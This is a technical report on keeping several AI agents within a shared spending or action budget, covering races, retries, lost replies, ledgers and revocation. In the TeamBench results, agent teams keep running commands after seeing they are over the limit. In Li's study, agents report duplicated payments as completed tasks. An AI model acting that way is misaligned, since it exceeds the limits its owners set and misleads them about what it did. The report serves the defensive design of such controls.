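Agents can exceed a shared limit even when nobody has withdrawn or changed their permissions. When agents share a limit on spending or on the number of actions, each purchase or action leaves less for the others.

### Two purchases that each fit the budget

Suppose a company gives two agents a shared budget of $10, and each wants to buy something for $6:

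| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Money spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads "spent: 0" | Reads "spent: 0" | 0 |
| 2 | Finds that 0 + 6 is within 10, and pays | | 6 |
| 3 | | Finds that 0 + 6 is within 10, and pays | 12 |
| 4 | Saves "spent: 6" | Saves "spent: 6" | 12 |

Each agent's arithmetic was correct, but together they spent $12. The record now shows only $6 spent, so a third agent could spend another $4. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example in which two agents each take the one remaining unit. Both then write a balance of zero, which looks right to anyone who checks later.

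Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, states the problem as a proposition: agents that each check only their own spending can't protect a budget they share. Let B be the budget and s_i the amount agent i has spent:

```
what agent i checks:   s_i ≤ B
what has to hold:      s_1 + s_2 + … + s_m ≤ B
```

One counterexample proves that individual checks don't guarantee that agents stay within a shared budget. If nothing has been spent and two agents each spend the full budget B, both pass their own check, but the total is 2B. With m agents, the total can reach m × B, so 40 agents sharing $10 could spend $400.

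The proposition rules out any remedy, including a more capable model, that only makes each agent more careful about its own spending. It doesn't rule out coordination, because agents that tell one another about a purchase and wait for agreement before paying are no longer checking independently.

### Teams that could see the total

Heng tested several remedies on TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier work on a task together. In one task, the three agents share a limit of 20 commands. All the agents used the same OpenAI model, and each version of the team made five attempts.

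| Version | Attempts over the limit |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that can see the current count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas: 14 commands for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams ran 57 to 72 commands. Showing them the count lowered the median from 70 to 29, still well over the limit.

The two enforced versions could not go over budget, so their zeros were certain in advance. Enforcement also didn't reduce the amount of work done. Teams stopped at 20 commands scored 0.874 on average for partial completion, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but they didn't have to meet the extra sign-off requirement for teams stopped at 20 commands. With five attempts at one task, small differences in these scores mean little.

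In an earlier round of the study, the guard failed because it counted the wrong thing. It limited entries in the task's internal record, while the benchmark's scoring counted shell commands. Teams ran 22 to 67 commands with a limit of 20, and the guard made no difference.

An agent that can see a count of 25 and runs another command is ignoring the limit, not acting on old information, so these teams did not need a race condition to overspend. TeamBench is therefore evidence for enforcing a shared limit outside the model, but it doesn't show how often parallel agents overspend because their checks overlap.

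### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents in which agents used more money or tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than their owners intended. The incidents come from 21 agent frameworks and related projects between 2023 and 2026. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and a fault in Claude Code cost a user $235 in four days.

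Khan chose projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs. He searched their public issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". He found 167 candidates and kept the 110 that stated a loss, described how the failure happened or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. These were the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers had acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

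Because Khan looked for projects with budget problems, his catalogue can't show how common such problems are. He also found qualifying reports in 12 of 20 popular agent projects that he chose without cost-related search terms. That suggests the problem extends beyond a few badly built frameworks, although only one person coded this sample.

Two people independently labelled each case in the main catalogue as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't directly validate the count of 63 confirmed incidents, because Khan sorted those from the rest in a separate step. By the labels alone, 82 of the 110 cases are bugs.

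The raters agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44. Khan sorted the cases into eight groups:

| Main cause | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that the owner couldn't see or that the software miscounted | 22 |
| Growing context sent to the model | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
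| Images and other media that used far more tokens than expected | 6 |

The 11 delegation cases come from six frameworks and are counted out of all 110 cases, not just the 63 confirmed incidents. Agreement between raters was weak, so another rater might count noticeably more or fewer. Even so, retries are the most frequently reported cause, appearing more than twice as often, and a company that protects its budget only against parallel spending would still be exposed to them.

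### Three workers with money for two calls

To isolate the race between parallel workers, Khan built a small program in which three workers share one budget and each calls Claude Haiku 4.5 once. The budget is 60 thousandths of a cent and each call costs 23, so two calls fit within the budget but three exceed it, at 69.

In the unprotected Python version, each worker checks the budget, waits for the model's answer and then records the cost. While one worker waits, the others run their checks against the same balance, so all three pass. This can happen even in a program that executes only one instruction at a time, because waiting for the model lets another worker start.

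Khan compared it with four protected versions. Before each call, these reserve 31, a cautious estimate of the cost:

| Version | Budget | Calls made | Spent | Runs over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python, no protection | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, with a lock around each reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, larger budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
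| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last version spent only 1 because its prompt was much shorter. Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 runs amount to one repeated demonstration, not 30 independent trials. They show how the race works but not how often it occurs.

The unprotected program overspends only when the three calls together cost more than the budget. With a budget of 69 or 100, it stays within the limit, so a test with a large budget would miss the fault.

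The protected versions also differ in how much work they allow. The lock allowed only one call because two reservations of 31 exceed the budget of 60. After that call returned its unused 8, the balance of 37 could have covered another, but the other workers had already been refused and didn't try again. Splitting the budget gave each worker 20, which was too little for any call, so that version made no calls.

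### Reserving from one ledger

The locked versions follow the usual remedy, which is to keep one record of the budget and make each reservation atomic. In a database, a reservation of $6 could be a single statement:

```
UPDATE budgets SET reserved = reserved + 6
WHERE id = 'task' AND spent + reserved + 6 <= cap
```

If the cap is 10, nothing has been spent, and A and B each request 6, only the first request succeeds, because the second would bring the total to 12. After a purchase, the software moves the actual price from "reserved" to "spent" and releases the rest of the reservation.

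The condition tests the total and not a version number, so purchases that fit together can all go ahead without invalidating one another.

Money has to be reserved before it is spent. Khan tested five existing controls with a budget of two cents, and all five allowed overspending in each of 30 runs. Three of them, in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limit the number of steps or turns, which is a poor measure of cost. The other two track money but add each call's cost only after the call returns, so they don't stop the call that exceeds the budget. When many agents have calls in progress, each of those calls can add to the excess.

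Reserving budget before a call requires an estimate, because the actual cost isn't known until the model has finished its answer. Khan's standard method bases the estimate on the size of the request and the maximum length of the answer, then adds a safety margin. He says this reserves four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls reserved far more than they used.

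If a budget is $6 and each call costs 10 cents but reserves 60, only 10 calls can run at once, although the budget would pay for 60. The unused 50 cents becomes available again when each call finishes, but once less than 60 cents of the budget is unspent, no further call can start.

Khan's test with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, shows this effect. With a budget of five cents, the agent completed 22 of 40 tasks and had spent 4.04 cents when the software began to refuse the rest. Each call cost about 0.18 cents but reserved about 1.04. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more calls but couldn't cover one reservation. In another run, four subagents shared the same budget and together spent four cents. They made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls because the ledger handles requests in the order they arrive, which keeps total spending within the budget but doesn't divide it fairly.

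With better estimates, less money has to be reserved for each call. An estimator that adjusts to past calls reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Having the provider count the tokens first reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

A low estimate is more dangerous than a high one because it lets the ledger approve spending that breaks the limit. Khan warns that estimates can be too low for reasoning models, which may generate hidden text that the owner pays for but the limit on the answer's length doesn't cover. He recommends the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main safeguard for those models.

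### When workers can't reach the ledger

Agents that share a single ledger also have to stop work when they lose contact with it. Zhu and Wang show that no rule avoids this for money that agents still hold in common. Suppose a network failure separates two agents when one unit is left. Neither agent can tell whether the other has spent it. If both are allowed to spend the unit, they may spend it twice, and if neither is, it sits idle. The system can keep the unit usable during the failure without risking a double spend only by assigning it to one of them beforehand.

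If each of n workers receives a fixed share B / n of the budget B, they can work without contacting anyone, and the total can't exceed B as long as each stays within its share. The drawback is that workers can't use each other's unspent money. If two agents have $5 each, neither can buy a $6 item, even if the other has nothing to do. If only one of n workers has work, it can't use the other (n − 1) / n of the budget, which is 97.5% for 40 workers. The problem is worse when agents create subagents as they go, because nobody knows in advance how many shares to set aside.

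Transferable shares reduce the waste. They build on escrow, a method that Patrick O'Neil published for databases in 1986. It lets several transactions draw on the same total at once by setting aside what each may need. Bounded counters apply the idea to copies of a database in different places: each copy holds the right to subtract a certain amount and can use that right while disconnected. For two agents that hold $5 each, a transfer could work like this:

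1. A needs $6 and asks B for $1.
2. B lowers its own share to $4 and records the transfer.
3. A accepts the transfer, which raises its share to $6.
4. A makes the purchase, leaving $4 with B.

Between steps 2 and 3, neither agent can spend the dollar in transit. At every moment,

```
shares + money in transit + money reserved + money spent = 10
```

If the network fails before step 2, A has to wait, but both agents can still spend their own $5. If it fails after step 2, the dollar may stay in transit until they reconnect. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, every transfer has an identifier, so a message that arrives twice raises A's share only once. B can't take the dollar back just because A hasn't replied, since A may already have accepted it.

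Zhu and Wang prove that total spending stays within the budget under stated assumptions, including that every purchase goes through a gateway that enforces the purchase's maximum price. They also used a model checker to explore possible sequences of events and ran two processes that crashed at chosen points. These tests cover only the faults they chose to include and don't cover use by a company with live payment services.

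### Budgets that a program can't copy

The shares protect the limit only if the program never uses one of them twice. A developer might pass the same budget object to three workers by mistake, or let a parent agent keep spending money it has handed to a subagent. Khan's Rust library makes these mistakes impossible to compile. It uses affine types, which allow a program to use a value at most once:

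- Spending from a budget destroys the old budget and returns a new one with the remainder.
- Splitting a budget destroys the original and returns two smaller ones.
- The library offers no operation for copying a budget.

Khan translated the unprotected Python program into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three, so enforcing the limit no longer depends on a developer remembering to add a lock. The limit is no stronger than it would be with correct locking, and for a single agent a four-line Python counter performed just as well.

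The types also don't check whether an estimate is high enough, and they protect the budget only within one running program. If a company runs two copies on different machines and starts each with the full budget, the compiler reports no error. Adoption is also limited because none of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue is written in Rust.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Idle money | When the network splits |
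| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ledger with atomic reservations | The total holds if each reservation covers the real cost | The unused part of every reservation in progress | Agents that can't reach the ledger have to stop |
| Fixed shares | The total holds if no worker exceeds its share | Whatever idle workers don't use | Each worker continues with its own share |
| Transferable shares | The same, while shares move between workers | Less than with fixed shares, plus money in transit | Each worker continues, but transfers have to wait |
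| Budget types | The program can't copy or reuse a share | Depends on how the program divides the budget | No protection between machines |

Agents working for one company can usually reach a single ledger, which wastes the least budget when some agents are busy and others are idle. Transferable shares are a better fit when agents must keep spending during a network failure. Types can be added to either approach because they prevent programming mistakes rather than a particular kind of overspending.

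### A split that creates money

Dividing a budget needs checks of its own, as a bug in Concordat shows. Concordat is a Python library that controls which tools an agent may use at each stage of a conversation. It also gives each agent a budget for tokens, tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, the library takes the new agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget. According to Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances:

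```
parent's budget before the split:            10
allowance for the child:                     −5
parent's budget afterwards:     10 − (−5) =  15
```

The parent can now spend 15. Checking that the two budgets still add up to the original would not catch this, because 15 + (−5) = 10. The software has to check every amount separately, and version 0.0.4 requires each to be finite and not negative. That version also fixed a fault that let agents continue after spending their whole dollar budget. If a parent's allowance of something is limited, Concordat also requires the child's allowance of it to be limited.

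Khan's library avoids the negative allowance by storing budgets as unsigned integers, which can't be negative. It still relies on budgets being small enough that adding two of them doesn't cause an overflow.

Combining shares can also count the same money twice. If two subagents each send a reviewer a reference to the same $5 share and the software adds them, the reviewer has $10. Zhu and Wang therefore allow a merger only when the shares have no money in common, and they remove the old shares in the same atomic step that creates the new one.

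### Provider caps

Companies that sell access to models already keep running totals of spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a hard limit for an organisation or project, after which OpenAI refuses further requests. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, a project's limit covers all traffic billed to that project. Forty agents in one project therefore share one total, however many keys they use. Spending can go slightly over the limit because OpenAI takes some time to enforce it.

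Anthropic and Mistral offer similar limits for a workspace, their equivalent of a project. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the service returns an error once an organisation or workspace has reached the limit it set. Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* says Mistral suspends a workspace's access until the next month or an administrator raises the limit.

Companies that use Anthropic's gateway for its apps can also cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* explains that the gateway blocks a developer's next request after the total has passed the cap. The gateway therefore doesn't stop the request that takes the total past the cap, or others already in progress. It also relies on its own estimate of spending, not the provider's bill.

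These caps apply to accounts and billing periods, whereas a grant usually covers one task. A company could approximate a per-task cap by giving the task its own project, but that cap would still cover only the cost of running the model. An agent can book a $600 hotel room using a few cents' worth of tokens, so the company needs a separate total for what its agents buy.

### Payment limits

A spending limit attached to a credential may not provide that total. AIP, a protocol that carries an agent's identity and permissions across services, includes a dollar limit that can shrink but not grow when an agent delegates. Zhu and Wang point out that this limit is a ceiling for each token, not a running balance. Like Parakhin's limit on operations per credential, it therefore doesn't cap what several subagents do together. AIP leaves it to the software that runs the agents to add up their purchases.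 Zhu and Wang also found no running balance in a draft internet standard for passing an agent's permissions through a chain of services.

Khan describes ATXP, a payment service whose gateway refuses requests once an agent's prepaid wallet is empty. Agents that share a wallet draw on the same balance, but the gateway can't stop a request already in progress from costing more than expected.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further by checking the total before every payment. In its example, a family hires a travel agent with a budget of €2,000, including fees. Before each booking, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the booking keeps total commitments within €2,000. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and controls the booking tools, so the agent can't pay without going through it.

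Their design covers one agent under one contract. If the family hired two agents under separate contracts with a €2,000 limit each, both could keep to their contracts and spend €4,000 between them. A payment mandate, which is a signed statement of what an agent may buy, has the same problem. A €2,000 maximum in the mandate limits several agents together only if one service tracks every payment made under it and reserves the money before each payment.

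## Lost replies and repeated payments

Software that reserves money before a payment must later record it as spent or return it to the budget. If the payment request gets no reply, neither choice is safe, because the payment may or may not have gone through.

### What a missing reply can mean

Suppose an agent asks a bank to transfer $500 and the request times out. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may still be working on it, or the bank may have made the transfer but the reply got lost. The agent receives no reply in any of these cases. Checking the account doesn't always help, because a transfer in progress won't appear there and some services take minutes to list completed actions.

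Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out how many effects each choice produces. For the transfer, their scheme gives:

| The agent's next step | The request never ran | It is still running | It finished but isn't visible yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat it with the original idempotency key | 1 transfer | 1 transfer | 1 transfer |
| Repeat it with a new key | 1 transfer | 2 transfers | 2 transfers |
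| Don't repeat it | none | 1 transfer | 1 transfer |

The first row assumes that the bank recognises the key. Otherwise, the agent risks either paying twice or not paying at all. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a retry justified only if the service guarantees that it will act once on requests with the same key, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. An agent that retries without either has taken an unjustified risk, even if only one transfer results.

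### How often agents act twice

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, deployments and similar work, in 25,930 episodes. The instructions normally asked for every action to happen exactly once. Six of the models were frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and their results depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Episodes with a duplicate |
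| --- | --- |
| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded but the service reported an error | 8% |
| The request was still in progress when it timed out | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The first figure is low because these models usually check before they retry. But if the first request is still in progress, the check finds nothing and the agent may retry, so both requests complete. GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of these episodes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%.

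Waiting before the retry didn't help. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute still acted twice. Nearly all of them had waited for the service's documented delay in listing completed actions, but that delay starts only when an action completes, and their first action hadn't completed yet.

Frontier models produced duplicates at a rate of 13% for actions they couldn't look up, compared with about 30% for actions they could look up but that had no key. When they couldn't look up an action, they usually asked a human operator, who in the simulation knew what had happened.

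Li caused every fault deliberately, so these rates don't measure how often agents pay twice in ordinary use. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate payment, the agent reported the task as completed, so an owner can't rely on the agent to notice the duplicate.

### One confirmation and two tokens

A lost reply can also defeat a system built to stop anyone from using a permission twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* describes how:

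1. A user confirms a transfer of $500.
2. The issuer creates token z₁, which works once.
3. The agent uses z₁ and the transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost.
4. The agent asks for permission to make the same transfer.
5. The issuer knows that z₁ has been used, but has no record connecting the new request to the earlier confirmation. It creates token z₂.
6. The agent uses z₂, and another $500 leaves the account.

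The paper calls this semantic replay. Tying each token to an exact operation doesn't prevent it. In the paper's tests, SUDP, an earlier system that ties tokens this way, blocked reuse of the first grant but still allowed a new grant for the same confirmation.

The paper's own system, CapLease, identifies an authorisation without referring to any token:

```
σ = (user, operation, arguments, target)
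α = (σ, e, b)
```

Here σ is the action, e is the event in which the user confirmed it, and b is the number of times it may happen. The ledger allows only one record for each combination of σ and e. If the agent asks again after a lost reply, it gets the existing record and no additional permission. A user who wants to send another $500 can confirm again, which creates a new e. The confirmation screen therefore has to handle its own retries correctly. Otherwise, a user who taps "confirm" twice on a slow connection could authorise two transfers.

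Each permitted use then moves through three states:

| State | What the ledger records | What happens after a crash or timeout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issued | The permission exists and nobody has started to use it | The agent can still start the transfer |
| Prepared | One worker has claimed it and has an idempotency key | The agent repeats the request with the same key |
| Committed | The bank has returned a receipt with that key | There is nothing left to repeat |

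A permission moves from Issued to Prepared by compare-and-swap, so only one of several competing workers can succeed. This happens before the worker sends the request to the bank, because the ledger and the bank can't normally share a transaction. The permission never returns to Issued after that. If a worker retries a request after the bank has already made the transfer, the bank recognises the key and returns the earlier result.

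Revocation goes through the same ledger. If the owner revokes the permission before it reaches Prepared, the transfer can't start. If the owner revokes it later, recovery continues with the existing key, so the transfer may still complete.

### How CapLease performed

The paper first measured how often agents ask to repeat an action. It tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, running each combination three times, for 10,152 runs in total. The models made an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

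| Uncertain outcome | Runs with a repeated call |
| --- | --- |
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

These figures count requests, not double payments, and repeating a call is the right choice if the first one never ran. That partly explains why 58% is much higher than the 0.5% Li found for lost replies. But an issuer that tracked only tokens created a new token for every repeated request, while CapLease created none.

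For each of the 282 actions, eight workers tried to use the same permission at once, and CapLease never allowed more than one use. None of the 14,100 races between a revocation and an attempt to start the action broke the rules. The researchers also killed and restarted the software at twelve different points across 12,000 runs. No action happened twice as long as the receiving service honoured the key, but duplicates reappeared with a service that ignored it.

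CapLease and an ordinary server ledger both passed every replay test, using the same records and the same three states. CapLease gives the agent a signed document that lists the terms of the permission, while the Server Ledger keeps those terms on a server and gives the agent only a reference. A company can therefore prevent semantic replay without a new kind of token, by using a database that stores each confirmation and updates its state atomically. In the tests, the three steps took an average of 0.92 milliseconds.

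### A refund that pays for a third purchase

Lost replies can also corrupt a shared budget. Zhu and Wang give an example in which an owner authorises two payments and a coordinator allots one each to agents A and B. The table compares a controller that refunds A's payment after a timeout with one that keeps it charged:

| Step | Payments left, with refund | Payments made, with refund | Payments left, no refund | Payments made, no refund |
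| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment and gets no reply | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The controller gives up on A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B asks to pay again | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 (refused) |
| A's original payment completes | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

With the refund, the agents make three payments under a permission for two because the balance is wrong. An atomic reservation would still allow B's second request, which comes later and relies on the latest balance. Parallel workers can also overspend, but they do so because they read the same balance at once.

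A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because when the controller gives up, it still can't tell whether the payment never ran or will complete later. The refund is safe in the first case but causes overspending in the second.

Li proves a similar result for retries without a key. If an agent always finishes its task within time T when its first request never ran, it must retry within T. But for any T, the first request could instead be slow and complete after more than T + λ, where λ is the delay before completed actions become visible. Until it retries, the agent receives the same information as if the request had never run, so it retries in this case too, and the action happens twice.

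The proof allows one exception. If the service guarantees that every request finishes within a time Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. Few real services make this guarantee. When all delayed requests in Li's tests took 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got the right result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait succeeded in only 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes. Idempotency keys, attached automatically, succeeded in 94% and took 1.5 minutes.

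### Keeping uncertain payments charged

Zhu and Wang's rule is that money stays charged to the budget while the outcome is unknown. Their first conservation law extends the sum they use for transferable shares to cover unknown outcomes:

```
A + T + R + Q + C + F = B
```

B is the original budget. A is the money available to spend, T is money in transit between agents, and R is money reserved for requests that haven't been sent yet. Q is money quarantined because a request may have taken effect but nobody has confirmed it. C is money committed to payments with a known outcome, and F is money forfeited because an administrator has given up on finding out whether a request took effect.

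The distinction between R and Q matters after a crash because the software can return a request's money at once only if the records prove that the request never left. The software therefore moves the money from R to Q just before sending the request, and a crash between those two steps can block money for a request that never left.

The first law alone doesn't catch the bad refund. After B's second payment, the ledger shows two payments committed and none available, which adds up to two. The third payment is missing from the ledger altogether. The second law connects the ledger to what happens outside it:

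```
for every payment p:   exactly one operation o covers p
Σ actual cost of settled payments
  + Σ maximum cost of unresolved operations  ≤  B
```

Every real payment must have its own charge in the ledger, and the budget must be large enough even if every unresolved payment went through at its highest possible price. Forfeited amounts count as unresolved here. The refund breaks this law because it removes the charge that should have covered A's payment.

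Quarantined money can leave Q in three ways:

- A receipt shows that the payment succeeded. The actual cost moves to C and any remainder becomes available.
- The receiving service proves that it never accepted the request, and installs a fence so that it can't accept it later. The full amount becomes available.
- An administrator forfeits the amount, which then never becomes available again.

A fence alone isn't enough, because the service may have accepted the request before the fence was in place. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) sets the same condition for its reservations. Authoritative proof that the transaction was aborted can release a reservation, but a timeout or missing receipt can't.

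Zhu and Wang ran a model checker on a small model of these rules with two agents and two units of budget. It checked all 16,592 reachable states and found no violation. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, it quickly found a sequence of steps that broke the rules.

They also ran ten schedules on a working version with separate databases for the agents' budget and the payment gateway. They killed a process nine times, for example just before or just after it saved a payment's outcome. A separately written checker found no violations. Its checks on the second law also caught a version with timeout refunds. The tests used no real payment provider.

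### Retries that look like new requests

The main objection, from Zhou and Zhang, is that an agent may change its request after a timeout, so the identifier no longer matches. For example, the agent might change the note on a transfer, send $250 twice or try another payment service.

Some ways of creating keys make this worse. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period. A changed note therefore produces a different key. Even an identical retry gets a different key if another agent sends it or the next time period has begun.

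Models can also choose the wrong key when the right one is available. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a timed-out action and a second key that gave no protection. When they labelled the second key "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When they labelled it "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, always chose correctly. Software outside the model can avoid this error by storing the key and attaching it to every retry, as CapLease does.

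Rewording is harder to handle, because the software has to recognise that two different calls would do the same thing. CapLease converts each call to a standard form, using rules written for each tool. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* tested this on 648 pairs of calls for 27 high-risk tools, half of them equivalent and half with different effects. The rules reduced the share of equivalent pairs that the system missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, or about 3 of 324. The system never mistook two different actions for the same one, an error that could block a legitimate payment.

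These results answer the part of the objection about wording, at least for tools with carefully written rules. They don't cover splitting a payment or switching to another service, because the new calls are different actions. CapLease ties a confirmation to one exact action, so a confirmation for $500 wouldn't match two transfers of $250, and the agent would have to ask the user again. But a user who doesn't know that the original transfer succeeded might well say yes.

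A broader permission, such as "buy one of these from any shop", has no exact action to match. The conservation rule helps here because it works without identifying retries. An unresolved first order still counts as the one permitted purchase, whichever shop the agent tries next. This requires all the shops to be behind the same control.

The conservation rule gives less protection when there is money to spare. With a $2,000 budget and one uncertain payment of $500, a second $500 payment for the same invoice still fits. The rule limits the total loss to $2,000 but doesn't prevent the duplicate, so a company with a large shared budget also needs to match equivalent requests.

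### What the receiving service has to provide

The agent's records can't show whether a bank acted on a request. CapLease can make every retry carry the same key, but a bank that ignores keys may still pay each time.

Li measured the effect of keys by adding them to every simulated service that lacked them and whose actions were unsafe to repeat, while changing nothing else. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of episodes. Agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault. They retried a request that was still in progress with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68% of those retries produced a duplicate. Two agents changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both performed the action twice.

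The first request has to include the key, since a service can't match a retry to a request that was sent without one. The service must also keep the key until the agent retries. The email service Resend keeps keys for 24 hours, so an agent that resumes after a weekend and retries an email with the old key could send the email twice.

Idempotency keys make it safe to repeat a payment, but they don't make it safe to release its money for something else. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, list what a service must offer before an agent's software can do that:

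1. A stable identifier for the original request.
2. A way to end that request permanently, so that the service rejects it if it arrives later.
3. A lookup that distinguishes a completed action from a cancelled one.
4. A record of the result that lasts as long as recovery might take.

They tested these conditions on the test system of Stripe, a payment company. In 30 trials, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment at overlapping times. The cancellation won every time, and Stripe never charged a cancelled payment. In ten other trials, the software crashed after Stripe had cancelled a payment but before the cancellation was saved locally. After restarting, the software did not start a replacement payment until it had checked with Stripe, and then it made exactly one. The samples are small, come from a test system, and include no case in which the confirmation won, so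 they support the design but don't guarantee how Stripe behaves in every case.

If a service doesn't meet these conditions, AID-Guard keeps the amount charged and allows neither an automatic retry nor a replacement.

### The cost of blocked funds

A company with a $2,000 budget and one uncertain $500 payment has $1,500 left to spend. Four such payments would stop its agents from buying anything, even if none had gone through. The blocked amount can also exceed the likely cost, because Zhu and Wang's method holds the maximum price until a receipt arrives. If the service never provides evidence, the money stays blocked indefinitely.

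They also warn that a faulty or compromised agent could tie up its whole share by starting payments and leaving them unresolved. They suggest limiting how much each agent can reserve and having a person review large or old unresolved payments. For large payments, they recommend services that let the software look up the outcome.

Such a service can keep the delay short. Tong and colleagues' prototype took an average of 10 seconds to recover the result of a payment whose reply was lost, and 14.5 seconds to establish that nothing had happened and release the money.

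A company could instead release the money early and ask for a refund if it pays twice. That may be reasonable for a call costing a few cents, but Zhu and Wang point out that a refund can fail or cost money, and that the agents will still have exceeded their limit.

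## Requirements that can be tested

The cases so far suggest seven requirements for a system in which several agent instances share a grant. They are this report's synthesis, and no standard or single paper sets them out in this form. The table gives each requirement's invariant (a condition that must always hold), test, pass criterion and main assumption. D is a number the system's operator declares before the test.

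| Requirement | Invariant | Test | Pass criterion | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Atomic authority | The grant and the facts behind it are valid when each effect commits | Pause a request after its last separate check, change one fact, then let it continue | No invalid effect commits | The policy lists every relevant fact |
| 2. Shared limit | Confirmed and unresolved effects of all instances stay within the grant | Release many requests at once when little of the limit is left | The total never exceeds the limit | All instances draw on one record, or on shares that add up to the limit |
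| 3. Bounded revocation | After the owner withdraws a grant, all its instances together produce at most D more effects | Revoke at different points while every instance is active | No run exceeds D | If D depends on expiry times, the clocks are accurate |
| 4. Truthful stop | No effect commits after the system reports a stop | Stop a run that has slow tools, queued jobs and parallel branches | The service's log shows no later effect | The tester waits longer than the longest possible delay |
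| 5. Safe retry | Retrying adds no authority, and an unknown outcome stays charged | Lose a reply, delay a request or deliver it twice, then retry | One confirmation produces at most one effect | The service recognises the idempotency key for long enough |
| 6. Precise revocation | Work that depends on the revoked grant ends, and independently authorised work continues | Give one worker jobs under two grants and revoke one | Only jobs under the revoked grant stop | Every job records the grant it relies on |
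| 7. Honest uncertainty | The system reports success only with evidence from every service involved | Withhold one receipt | The result is "unknown" | The tester knows the true state |

Every row also depends on complete mediation. A tester can partly check this by trying other routes to the service, such as a direct network connection from one of the agent's tools.

Experiments support some of the seven requirements better than others. To test atomic authority, Santos-Grueiro forced changes between check and commit, as did Zheng and colleagues, and atomic checks stopped the resulting unauthorised writes in both studies. Khan found that actions in real frameworks still took effect after a stop was reported, and the CapLease experiments covered retries with crashes and competing workers. The evidence for precise revocation is thinner, because Zhu and Wang ran their scripted shutdowns on a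 local ledger. Bounded revocation has the weakest support, because Parakhin derived limits for one credential at a time and checked them only in simulation.

For shared limits, *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) compared two ways of approving purchases by a fleet of agents. Every purchase stayed within its own price cap and rate limit. When the software checked only those limits, the fleet exceeded its tolerance for total losses in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared budget, the fleet never exceeded the tolerance, but it left about half of it unused because the ledger charged each purchase at a cautious estimate, roughly twice the average.

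### When a revocation is complete

To report a stop truthfully, a system has to know when a revocation has taken effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway (a program that passes agents' tool calls to services) starts to refuse the old permission.
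6. No further effect commits during a set period.

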